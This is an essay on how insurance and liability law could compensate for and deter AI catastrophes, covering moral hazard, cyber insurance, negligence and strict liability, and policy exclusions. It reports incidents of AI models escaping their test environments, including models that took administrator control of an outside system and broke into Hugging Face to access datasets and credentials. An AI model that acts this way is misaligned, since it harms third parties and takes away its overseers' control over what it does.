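First, customers must already be taking too little care, since an insurer can't improve on a firm that takes the right amount. For example, a homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street gains whenever a fire doesn't spread, so it has more reason than the homeowner to pay for fireproofing.

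Trout argues that AI developers take too little care for similar reasons. They are racing for market share, and precautions against rare catastrophes win few customers. Each would suffer if a rival caused an AI version of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, but each would prefer that the others pay to prevent it. Young companies with optimistic founders also tend to underestimate the risk of rare disasters. The argument is plausible, though it rests mostly on economic theory and comparisons with other industries, because no AI catastrophe of this kind has happened.

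Second, insurers must be able and willing to change what their customers do. The table compares the main conditions with the situation of frontier developers.

| Condition | Why it matters | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A few large customers | Inspecting each one is worth the cost | Yes |
| Large policies that cover catastrophes | The insurer can't afford to wait for losses and learn from them | No. Limits are low, and policies exclude many catastrophes |
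| Clear liability, preferably without proof of fault | Preventing harm saves the insurer more than legal manoeuvres do | No. There is almost no relevant case law |
| Harm that appears soon and is accidental | The insurer can link a loss to the customer's conduct | Partly. Criminals may misuse models |
| A risk that changes slowly | Precautions that worked last year still work | No |
| A specialist insurer with few competitors, ideally one its customers own | Rivals can't profit from its safety work | No |

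A legislature could help with the size of policies, the liability rules and the type of insurer, but it could do much less about how fast the technology changes.

The liability condition may matter most. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they cause unless those companies are also liable for them. Developers have little reason to buy liability cover if nobody can bring claims against them.

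Some of the best evidence that insurance can reduce harm comes from pollution insurance. In the studies Trout collects, insurance against small, frequent releases sometimes led to more harm, while insurance against large ones, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, appears to have led to less. This fits the theory that a large possible claim gives the insurer more reason to inspect.

Nuclear power is a closer match for AI catastrophes. American nuclear insurers employ engineers, inspect plants and adjust premiums to what they find. By the 1970s, they estimated the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. In a fleet of 100 reactors, that would mean one incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and one every 200 years by the government's. According to Trout, the insurers' estimate was the right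 order of magnitude.

Three Mile Island had liability insurance when its reactor partly melted down. The nuclear industry set up its own inspection body and an insurer owned by the plant operators only after the accident. That insurer now uses the inspections to set premiums. Nobody knows how many accidents the earlier insurance had prevented.

An insurer's conditions would probably influence AI developers more than its price. Trout treats a yearly premium above 10% of a policy's limit as exorbitant. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or about 4% of the $5 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on research and development in 2024. A company racing for a huge market might pay that. If it could not operate without the policy, it would find it harder to ignore an insurer that refused cover until it fixed a safeguard.

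### The cyber insurance record

Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law scholar, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make companies safer. Their main evidence comes from insurance against hacking and data breaches.

Cyber insurers have struggled to judge how well each customer protects itself. They can instead set premiums by facts that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry. These premiums may cover the insurer's claims, but they give a company little reward for improving its security. If AI insurers set premiums this way, a careful developer would pay about as much as a careless one of similar size.

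Insurers have also sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. After a breach, some supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because the findings could be used as evidence of negligence. This reduced the risk of a lawsuit but left the customer knowing less about how to prevent the next attack. Trout accepts this criticism and wants clearer liability and disclosure rules to prevent the same problem with AI.

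The two sides disagree less about whether cyber insurers can set profitable prices overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses and WannaCry caused $60 million, but claims that year came to only 32.4% of cyber premiums. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers had priced catastrophes fairly well, though Trout also gives 40% to 60% as the usual target and says a lower share suggests overpricing. The insurers had also excluded or capped many catastrophic losses, which makes it easier to stay profitable through a bad year.

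Claims then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised their premiums. Trout attributes the jump to the pandemic and notes that claims and premiums have since returned to earlier levels. Even if that is right, an insurer's profits show only that its premiums covered its claims, not that its customers became harder to hack.

Trout's stronger reply is that cyber insurers couldn't monitor their customers properly but have begun to acquire the tools to do so. They used to rely on annual questionnaires. Many now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, and insurers have largely agreed on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' worries about cyber risk with making multi-factor authentication standard. Two industry groups have started to pool data on losses.

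This shows that insurers can discipline their customers, but it took them a long time. The first cyber policies are several decades old, and Trout still describes the market as young. AI developers, meanwhile, release new models every few months.

AI's nearest equivalent to a security scan is *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Trout points out that this costs far less than stress-testing a nuclear plant. Red-teaming can show that a safeguard fails, but not how often the failure would lead to a billion-dollar loss, so it will probably help insurers more with ordinary claims than with catastrophes.

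Shared incident data may be harder to get. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a common database and governments to make companies disclose severe AI incidents. New York's law will produce incident reports, but it exempts them from public-records requests. The state's yearly summaries, which start in 2028, will contain only anonymous, combined figures, so insurers could not use them to tell careful developers from careless ones. The Illinois audits might be more useful if insurers asked to see them before selling a policy.

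Many insurers are avoiding the risk for now. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this "regulating by withdrawal". Refusing cover may discourage some businesses from using AI, but an insurer that has excluded AI losses loses no money if a developer's safeguards fail, so it has little reason to check them.

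## Liability for AI harm and the means to pay it

Unlike Jamaica's hurricane victims, people harmed by an AI system may be able to sue its developer or its *deployer*, the business that used it. To be compensated, they need a legal rule that makes the developer or deployer liable and a defendant with enough money to pay. The rules for AI are unsettled in the United States and only partly settled in Europe. Even under the rule most generous to victims, the largest losses would exceed what some leading developers could pay.

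### What a victim has to prove

Most claims for accidental harm rest on *negligence*. The victim must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, deletes part of a hospital's records and a patient gets the wrong drug. To win against the developer, the patient must show what a reasonable developer would have done differently, such as limiting what the agent could delete.

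The evidence for that is in the developer's files. American courts can order a defendant to hand over documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a proposal from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, therefore goes too far when it calls proof of negligence or defect an "impossible burden" for victims. But the patient would need experts to make sense of the documents, and could still lose.

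If a criminal uses a model in a catastrophic attack on a power grid, the developer can argue that the crime, not its own carelessness, caused the damage. That argument is weaker if the developer could have foreseen the crime. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing names malware and infrastructure attacks among the possible misuses of its models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. A victim's lawyer could quote the prospectus to argue that Anthropic could have foreseen such an attack.

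American courts also generally reject negligence claims from people who lost only income and had no prior relationship with the defendant. If a developer's carelessness caused a grid failure, a factory whose machines burned out might recover damages, but a restaurant that only lost a week's sales probably could not. Lost sales would be a large part of the damage from any long digital outage, and under this rule no one would be liable for most of them.

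*Product liability* focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If a car's wheel falls off because of a bad weld, the victim can win even if the factory took every care. An AI model that behaves dangerously is more like a car with a bad design. For design defects, many American states require the victim to show that a safer design was practical, which brings back much of the difficulty of proving negligence.

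The AI system also has to count as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but other courts need not follow that early ruling. Anthropic told investors that whether AI systems are products or services is still an open legal question, and warned that it could face claims for product liability, negligence and failure to warn (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*).

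Under *strict liability*, the victim has to prove only that the defendant's activity caused the harm. American courts apply this rule to a few activities, such as blasting, that stay dangerous even when people take reasonable care. The most capable AI models arguably fit that description, since testers keep finding ways around their safeguards. But courts are reluctant to apply the rule to common activities, and using AI is now very common. A legislature could decide whether strict liability covers AI more quickly than a series of lawsuits could.

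### New rules in Europe and proposals in America

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so negligence claims still depend on each country's own law.

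The EU's revised Product Liability Directive did pass, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles a question that is still open in America. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract.

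The directive still leaves out many losses that an AI catastrophe could cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. A business could not claim for lost records, nor could a worker claim for wages lost because an employer's systems failed.

If the liable company is insolvent, the directive also allows member states to use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones, preferably without public money. It does not require anyone to provide this compensation, or manufacturers to carry insurance.

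The Future of Life Institute's model bill would go further than either European measure. It would make frontier developers strictly liable if a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or if it significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Harms can be added together over 12 months, so a thousand separate losses of $1 million might qualify. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted on its own.

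If several companies helped develop the model, a victim could collect the full award from any of them, and that company would have to recover the others' shares. This would help the victim if one of the companies were bankrupt. A company that released a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

The bill would give many more victims a claim, but its list of key provisions does not include a duty to insure or hold reserves. Suppose a model causes $1 trillion of damage and its developer can pay only $100 billion. Without the bill, victims who cannot prove fault have no claim, so their loss is unallocated. With the bill, they can claim the full amount, but $900 billion of it is unfunded. In many countries, nuclear law combines strict liability with a cap on the amount owed and a duty to hold financial cover up to that cap.

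Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish certain information about the tools. The AI LEAD Act would create a duty to compensate victims, but neither bill would require developers to buy insurance.

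Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill in October 2026. The debate over it was about licensing outside evaluators, the government's power to block a model, and a clause overriding some state laws. None of those terms would provide compensation for victims. The override could even cost victims money, because negligence and product liability are mostly state law. Anthropic admitted that the clause was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

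In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on California's AI policy, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn against giving companies immunity in return for transparency or outside testing. A company with immunity would have much less reason to take precautions that the law did not specify. They are right that immunity would also remove the company as a payer without providing another.

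### How contracts move the loss

Many people harmed by AI will go first to the business they dealt with. If a travel company's AI agent cancels thousands of bookings, customers will complain to the travel company, which may never have seen the model's test results. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* let business customers build its models into services for their own users. How much the travel company can recover from the developer depends on their contract.

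Software vendors commonly cap their liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose the travel company pays $2 million a year for the model and owes its own customers $50 million. Under such a cap, it can recover at most $2 million from the developer, so it bears the other $48 million. If it has only $10 million of its own, its customers share $12 million at best, or 24 cents on the dollar.

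The cap binds only the companies that signed the contract. The travellers could still sue the developer directly, but they would need to win under one of the rules above, and their loss might count as purely financial. Weil and Arnold accept that businesses should be free to divide liability between themselves, except for harm to outsiders, who had no chance to negotiate.

Liability caps do much to keep developers solvent. If every Anthropic customer's cap equaled twelve months of fees and all of them claimed the maximum at once, the total would equal one year's revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that pace, the caps would total about $67 billion. Without caps, one fault that affected every customer could cost many times that.

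Anthropic warned in a September draft of its prospectus that its liability caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. An agent can delete data or move money, and these actions are hard to undo.

The company has also taken some losses back by contract. Its October prospectus discloses uncapped *indemnities*, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). An indemnity is a promise to pay what someone else owes on a certain kind of claim. In the travel example, an uncapped indemnity covering the cancelled bookings would move all $50 million to the developer.

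AI companies most often give indemnities for copyright claims, and an indemnity limited to copyright would not cover the loss from a cancelled booking. Even the broadest indemnity can pay out only what the company that gave it can afford. If one fault harmed thousands of customers, all their claims would have to be paid from the same funds.

The model bill would void any clause that requires another business to indemnify a frontier developer, so developers could not use contracts to shift their liability to other businesses. It would exempt deployers from its strict liability, but victims could still sue a careless deployer for negligence.

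### Why a large enough harm stops deterring

Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price. A company that must pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, and lawmakers do not have to know in advance which precautions work best. The comparison fails when the damage exceeds what the company owns, for reasons the economist Steven Shavell set out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

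Suppose a firm with wealth W spends x on a precaution against a harm of size H, and the yearly chance of the harm, p, falls as x rises. Society is best off when x + pH is as low as possible. A strictly liable firm that cares only about money minimizes x + p × min(H, W) instead, because it cannot lose more than it has.

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion has a system with a 0.2% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The firm could halve that chance by spending $0.5 billion a year.

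| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm | 0.2% | 0.1% | |
| Average harm to society | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Average cost of claims to the firm | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |

The precaution's benefit to society is twice its price, but its benefit to the firm is only a fifth of its price, so the firm does not buy it. The firm would buy it only if the firm itself were worth more than $500 billion.

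A negligence rule gives this firm a stronger incentive. If courts treat the precaution as reasonable care, a firm that takes it owes nothing after an accident. It saves its whole expected liability of $0.2 billion, instead of half. That saving is still less than $0.5 billion, but the firm now needs to be worth only $250 billion before it takes the precaution. This holds only if courts know what reasonable care is and victims can prove that the firm fell short, which is doubtful for AI.

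Negligence gives the firm a stronger incentive to take the precaution, but victims get nothing if the firm takes it and the accident happens anyway. Under strict liability, they would share $100 billion.

The same firm has little reason to insure fully. A $1 trillion policy would pay out an average of $2 billion a year, so the premium would be at least that much. Only $0.2 billion of the $2 billion would protect the firm's own wealth, while the other $1.8 billion would compensate people the firm could not otherwise have paid.

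Real companies have other reasons to be careful. Their managers may not want to hurt anyone, and a disaster could bring prosecution or a ban. Almazora reports that Anthropic delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it improved protections against theft, even though rivals might gain ground. But those protections also guarded the company's own property, so the delay is weak evidence that it would sacrifice as much to protect strangers.

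As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty might lead directors to buy the $0.5 billion precaution. But Delaware law gives the right to enforce the duty to stockholders, not to the people affected.

### What developers could pay

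Anthropic's prospectus gives an unusually clear view of an AI developer's finances. Mowshowitz reports that the company has $131 billion on hand of the $141 billion it has raised. The table compares that cash with losses of several sizes, ignoring other creditors' claims.

| Loss | Amount | Share that $131 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors | $1.5 billion | All |
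| Trout and colleagues' rough limit of conventional insurance | $50 billion | All |
| The trillion-dollar harm in Shavell's problem above | $1 trillion | 13% |
| Direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States | over $10 trillion | about 1% |

The cash would cover a loss of $50 billion, so the argument that AI developers are judgment-proof is weaker than it was when these companies were smaller. In 2024, when Trout called AI developers judgment-proof "to an extent", no start-up developer had close to $131 billion. At least on paper, one company could now pay for an AI incident far larger than any cyberattack so far.

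But the company has already promised much of that money to others. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are paid from that collateral, and victims usually share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. If suppliers claimed the full $800 billion alongside $1 trillion in victims' claims, both groups would get about 7 cents on the dollar, and the victims would receive $73 billion. Victims would probably get more, since suppliers could reduce their claims by selling the computing power to someone else.

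A catastrophe would also destroy much of what the company could otherwise sell. Investors might value a developer at several times its cash because they expect large profits from its models, but few would still expect those profits after one of the models had done $1 trillion of damage. Cash flow, which came to $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, would add little at first.

Some developers are much richer. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported a profit of about $100 billion for 2024, and investors value it at well over $1 trillion. In Shavell's problem, a firm of that size would buy the precaution. It could also pay a very large judgment over several years, if the court could reach the parent company's assets as well as those of the subsidiary that built the model. Liability will therefore deter richer developers much better than poorer ones, which may be more reckless.

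A victim cannot make Alphabet pay for damage that Anthropic caused unless a law requires rivals to share the unpaid part, as proposals for shared residual liability would. Compensation therefore depends on what the liable companies can pay, and the industry's total wealth may not help.

Insurance has fallen short even for moderate losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A year earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

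### Punitive damages for near misses

To restore the incentive that the judgment-proof problem removes, law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should charge developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe, while they can still pay. If a system caused modest harm but could have caused far worse, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the risk the developer took.

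For example, suppose the firm in Shavell's problem has a 10% chance each year of a near miss and a 0.2% chance of the trillion-dollar harm. There are then, on average, 50 near misses for every catastrophe. The catastrophe would leave $900 billion unpaid, so the firm should pay a fiftieth of that for each near miss. That is $18 billion, which a $100 billion firm can pay.

Suppose the $0.5 billion precaution halves the chance of a near miss as well as the chance of a catastrophe. It then saves the firm 5% of $18 billion, or $0.9 billion a year, plus the $0.1 billion it saved before. The total saving of $1 billion equals society's gain and exceeds the price of the precaution, so the firm buys it.

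This approach works only if near misses are common enough that the firm can pay the award. If the chance of one were below about 1.8% a year, the firm could not pay, and the judgment-proof problem would return. At 1%, for example, the right award would be $180 billion. A catastrophe that came without warning would produce no award.

The first year of highly autonomous agents has produced several incidents that might give rise to liability. According to Almazora, four of Anthropic's models broke out of their testing environments because of a setup error and reached outside computer systems for 10 to 34 hours. One took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed someone's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

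A court would have to decide how close such an event came to a catastrophe, and nobody knows how to measure that. If it assumed 500 near misses per catastrophe instead of 50, the award would fall from $18 billion to $1.8 billion. Weil and Arnold reject a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure that risk in advance. Weil's proposal has a similar weakness, though a court would have a real incident and the developer's records to examine.

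American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil wants them to drop. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss did $100 million of damage, an $18 billion award would be 180 times the compensation. The Court had earlier allowed judges to consider harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, which gives Weil an argument. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the case.

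Large awards would also give developers a reason to hide near misses. New York's reporting rules might counter this by making concealment illegal, although a $1 million penalty is small beside an $18 billion award. The award would ordinarily go to the victim of the near miss, so unless a law diverted it into a fund, the developer would have $18 billion less to compensate the victims of a later catastrophe. Weil's proposal is best judged as a form of prevention, and it is promising as one if courts can make even rough estimates of the risk.

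### The Hugging Face claim

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He asked OpenAI for complete records of what the models had done and for $100 million of computing power. He chose not to sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*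 (2026).

He might have struggled to win $100 million in court. The table applies the rules to the intrusion.

| Rule | Would it help Hugging Face? |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Possibly, but the provable loss may be small |
| American product liability | Doubtful. OpenAI was testing the models internally |
| American computer-crime law | Doubtful. The victim must show intentional access |
| The EU's revised directive | No. Only individuals can claim, and it does not cover older products |
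| The Future of Life Institute's model bill | No. It is not law, and the damage appears far below its threshold |

A negligence claim has the best chance of succeeding because OpenAI has supplied some of the evidence. In August it published a technical report acknowledging that earlier signals could have prevented the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue. A lawyer could use that to argue that the intrusion was foreseeable.

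Proving $100 million of harm would be harder. Hugging Face could claim the costs of investigating the intrusion, replacing credentials and repairing its systems, and perhaps lost business if customers left. It has not published a figure for any of these. Delangue's demand seems to reflect the seriousness of the event more than the damage it caused, and a court would ordinarily award compensation only for the damage.

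The punitive damages Weil proposes are meant to close that gap. In one incident, an AI system escaped its developer's control and broke into another company, and the harm was small partly because Hugging Face caught it. But a court can award punitive damages only if someone sues. Companies that depend on one another's products have good reasons to settle privately, so the most informative near misses may never reach court.

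OpenAI had agreed to neither of Delangue's requests by July 27, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. OpenAI's August report gave some of the explanation he wanted. OpenAI could afford the $100 million, but Hugging Face bears the cost unless there is a judgment or a settlement.

Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The sale will probably go through soon. Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI, would then decide whether to press the claim.

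## Where private insurance for AI losses stops

Insurance can increase how much a liable company can pay, and it can compensate a business that has nobody to sue. So far, though, it would cover little of the loss from an AI catastrophe. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI's cover reportedly stops at about $300 million. Many ordinary business policies do not mention AI, which leaves their holders unsure whether AI losses are covered.

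### Silent cover, exclusions and affirmative cover

Suppose a hardware chain's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products. The fumes damage her lungs, and a court orders the chain to pay her $2 million. The chain has a general liability policy, which insures it against claims from the public for injury and property damage.

If the policy doesn't mention AI losses, it provides *silent cover*. The insurer will probably pay, because the policy covers injuries and doesn't exclude those caused by AI. But the insurer could argue that the chatbot was giving professional advice, which many general liability policies exclude.

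If the policy has an AI *exclusion*, the chain has to pay the $2 million itself, and if it can't pay in full, part of the customer's loss goes uncompensated. If the chatbot had instead wiped the chain's own stock records, the chain would bear that loss unless it could recover the money from the developer.

*Affirmative cover* names the AI losses that the insurer will pay for, up to a limit.

In *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, an American research institute, searched for AI wording in the policies that insurers file with state regulators. Most insurers are silent on AI losses, according to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. The researchers used the filings to identify insurers that exclude AI losses and inferred that most of the rest were silent. This method misses part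 of the market because insurers of unusual risks can often sell policies without filing the wording. For example, the filings contained no standalone AI policy, though several companies sell one.

Silent cover worries insurers because they have charged nothing for it. Trout and colleagues believe the vast majority of the risk from AI agents falls under it. They also report that businesses' spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025, so insurers' exposure is probably growing even where their policy wording stays the same.

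### The exclusions of 2026

More than 80% of American property and casualty policies use standard forms from ISO, a unit of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO gave insurers optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. If the hardware chain's insurer added this exclusion, the chain would lose its cover for the injured customer's claim.

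The insurer Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for its specialty policies. It applies to the use, development and deployment of AI, staff training, and what a company tells the public about its AI. The policy would not pay if shareholders sued an executive for exaggerating what the company's AI could do or for disclosing too little about it.

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. In April, the news site The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Interest was still growing in July, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), which quoted a lawyer who works on insurance disputes describing a "major shift".

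These figures count permissions to exclude AI losses, and an insurer with permission can still choose to cover them. RAND has no data on how many insurers have added the ISO exclusions to their policies. CSIS expects that AI exclusions could become normal for the first time in the next round of renewals. Customers and their brokers may push back. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers adopt broad exclusions. Marsh earns its money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in policies that its clients will want to buy.

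### What businesses can buy

A small market in affirmative cover has developed alongside the exclusions. The table draws on Hinton and on *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, a group of insurance and reinsurance chief executives.

| Seller | What the cover is for |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Losses when a model performs worse than expected, including errors, bias and privacy violations |
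| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, misuse of other people's data, and breaches of the EU's AI Act, for firms that develop their own AI applications |
| Coalition | Security failures involving AI, and payments that staff make because of a deepfake |
| Armilla | Legal costs and damages when a model makes errors or underperforms |
| PICC (China) | Claims that AI-generated content infringed copyright or portrait rights, or damaged a reputation |

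Munich Re's experts examine a model before insuring it and base the price on its error rate. The customer can claim for some financial losses when the model underperforms, without waiting for anyone to sue. Like red-teaming, this assessment helps less with catastrophes, because a model's error rate on mortgage applications is weak evidence of how likely it is to help someone attack a power grid.

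Such specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. That would be plenty for the hardware chain, and probably for most businesses in most years.

How a policy counts losses can matter as much as its limit. Suppose a company that sells AI agents has a policy paying up to $25 million per loss, and one faulty update costs 40 of its customers $5 million each. If these count as 40 separate losses, the insurer owes $200 million, ignoring any yearly cap. If they count as one loss with a common cause, the insurer owes $25 million and the company must pay the other $175 million. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers define in the policy when several AI losses count as one.

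### What developers can buy

OpenAI's reported $300 million of insurance cover is the largest figure published for an AI developer. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* cites a person familiar with the policy who said the true amount was much lower. Cover of $300 million would pay a fifth of a settlement as large as Anthropic's $1.5 billion deal with authors, 30% of a $1 billion loss (New York's threshold for catastrophic property damage), and 0.6% of a $50 billion loss.

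The same article quotes Kevin Kalinich, the head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, who said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide models. He said insurers could not afford a provider's mistake that became a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Aon would earn commission on any cover it arranged, so it has no obvious reason to understate what insurers can offer.

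Some developers have considered paying claims with investors' money, which EconoFact calls *self-insurance*. This is a retention, and it could help victims if the developer put the money where other creditors could not reach it. Otherwise it adds nothing to what the company could already pay.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It adds that the insurance industry may lack both the capacity (money to pay claims) to cover the harm and the expertise to judge the risk well enough to price it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

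Companies list almost every possible risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but better evidence about what insurance is available, because Anthropic knows what cover insurers have offered it and at what price.

### Nine tests of insurability

Insurers have an established checklist for deciding whether they can cover a new kind of risk, the nine criteria in Baruch Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. In October 2025, Jia and colleagues applied these criteria to businesses' use of generative AI. The Geneva Association (2025) summary of their work singles out three problems: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and what insurers cannot find out about their customers.

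| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Finding for generative AI | Singled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Hard to judge unless someone tests systems systematically | No |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it could survive | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a massive scale | Yes |
| Average loss | Claims of moderate size | Misinformation and regulatory fines can be very costly | Yes |
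| Loss frequency | Enough claims to estimate the odds | Little data now, but probably enough in the medium term | No |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who know little that it doesn't | Insurers struggle to check the risks and how customers manage them | Yes |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers claims and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, perhaps too far for small firms | No |
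| Acceptable limits | Limits high enough to be worth buying | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits | No |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Insuring harmful or biased content may be controversial | No |
| Legal permissibility | Clear law | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing | No |

CSIS lists loss frequency, rather than average loss, among the outright failures. The association is more hopeful about frequency in its own report, because wider use of AI should produce more claims to learn from.

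Jia and colleagues say that their ratings are a matter of judgment. Insurers might want government help, which gives them some reason to call a risk hard to insure, but they also hope to sell the cover, and Jia and colleagues urge them to start with pilot products instead of waiting for perfect data. The report covers risks to businesses and leaves wider risks to society for separate study, so it probably understates how hard the worst losses are to insure.

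A risk can fail a criterion for insurability and still be partly insurable. When the maximum possible loss is too large for insurers to bear, they cap what they pay, which is why the policies on sale have low limits. A $25 million limit lets an insurer survive an otherwise unlimited risk, but the policyholder or the victims bear any loss above it.

Besides moral hazard, insurers face *adverse selection*, in which careless businesses buy more insurance than careful ones. The Geneva Association found some evidence of this in a survey it commissioned of 600 people who buy or influence insurance for companies in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90% saw a need for AI cover, but demand was strongest among heavy users and firms whose AI had already failed badly. If insurers can't tell these firms from safer ones, they must charge everyone more, and the safer ones may stop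 buying.

CSIS regards poor information as the most fundamental failure and thinks fixing it would make the others easier to repair. That is plausible for everyday claims, since an insurer that could inspect a chatbot could charge a fair price to cover its mistakes. It is less convincing for catastrophes, because an insurer that learned all its customers depend on the same model would sensibly sell less cover.

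### How one defect can reach thousands of policies

An insurer can pay large claims from small premiums because most of its customers have a good year when a few have a bad one. AI could undermine this through *accumulation risk*, the risk that one cause produces claims on many policies at once. A faulty model update could do so in five steps:

1. A developer releases an update that makes its model approve payments it should reject.
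2. Thousands of businesses that rent the model over the internet receive the update on the same day.
3. A retailer refunds orders that nobody returned, an accountant pays fake invoices for clients, and a clinic sends money to a fraudster.
4. The businesses claim on their cyber, crime and professional liability policies, which they bought from different insurers.
5. Those insurers turn to their reinsurers, and many of them turn to the same few.

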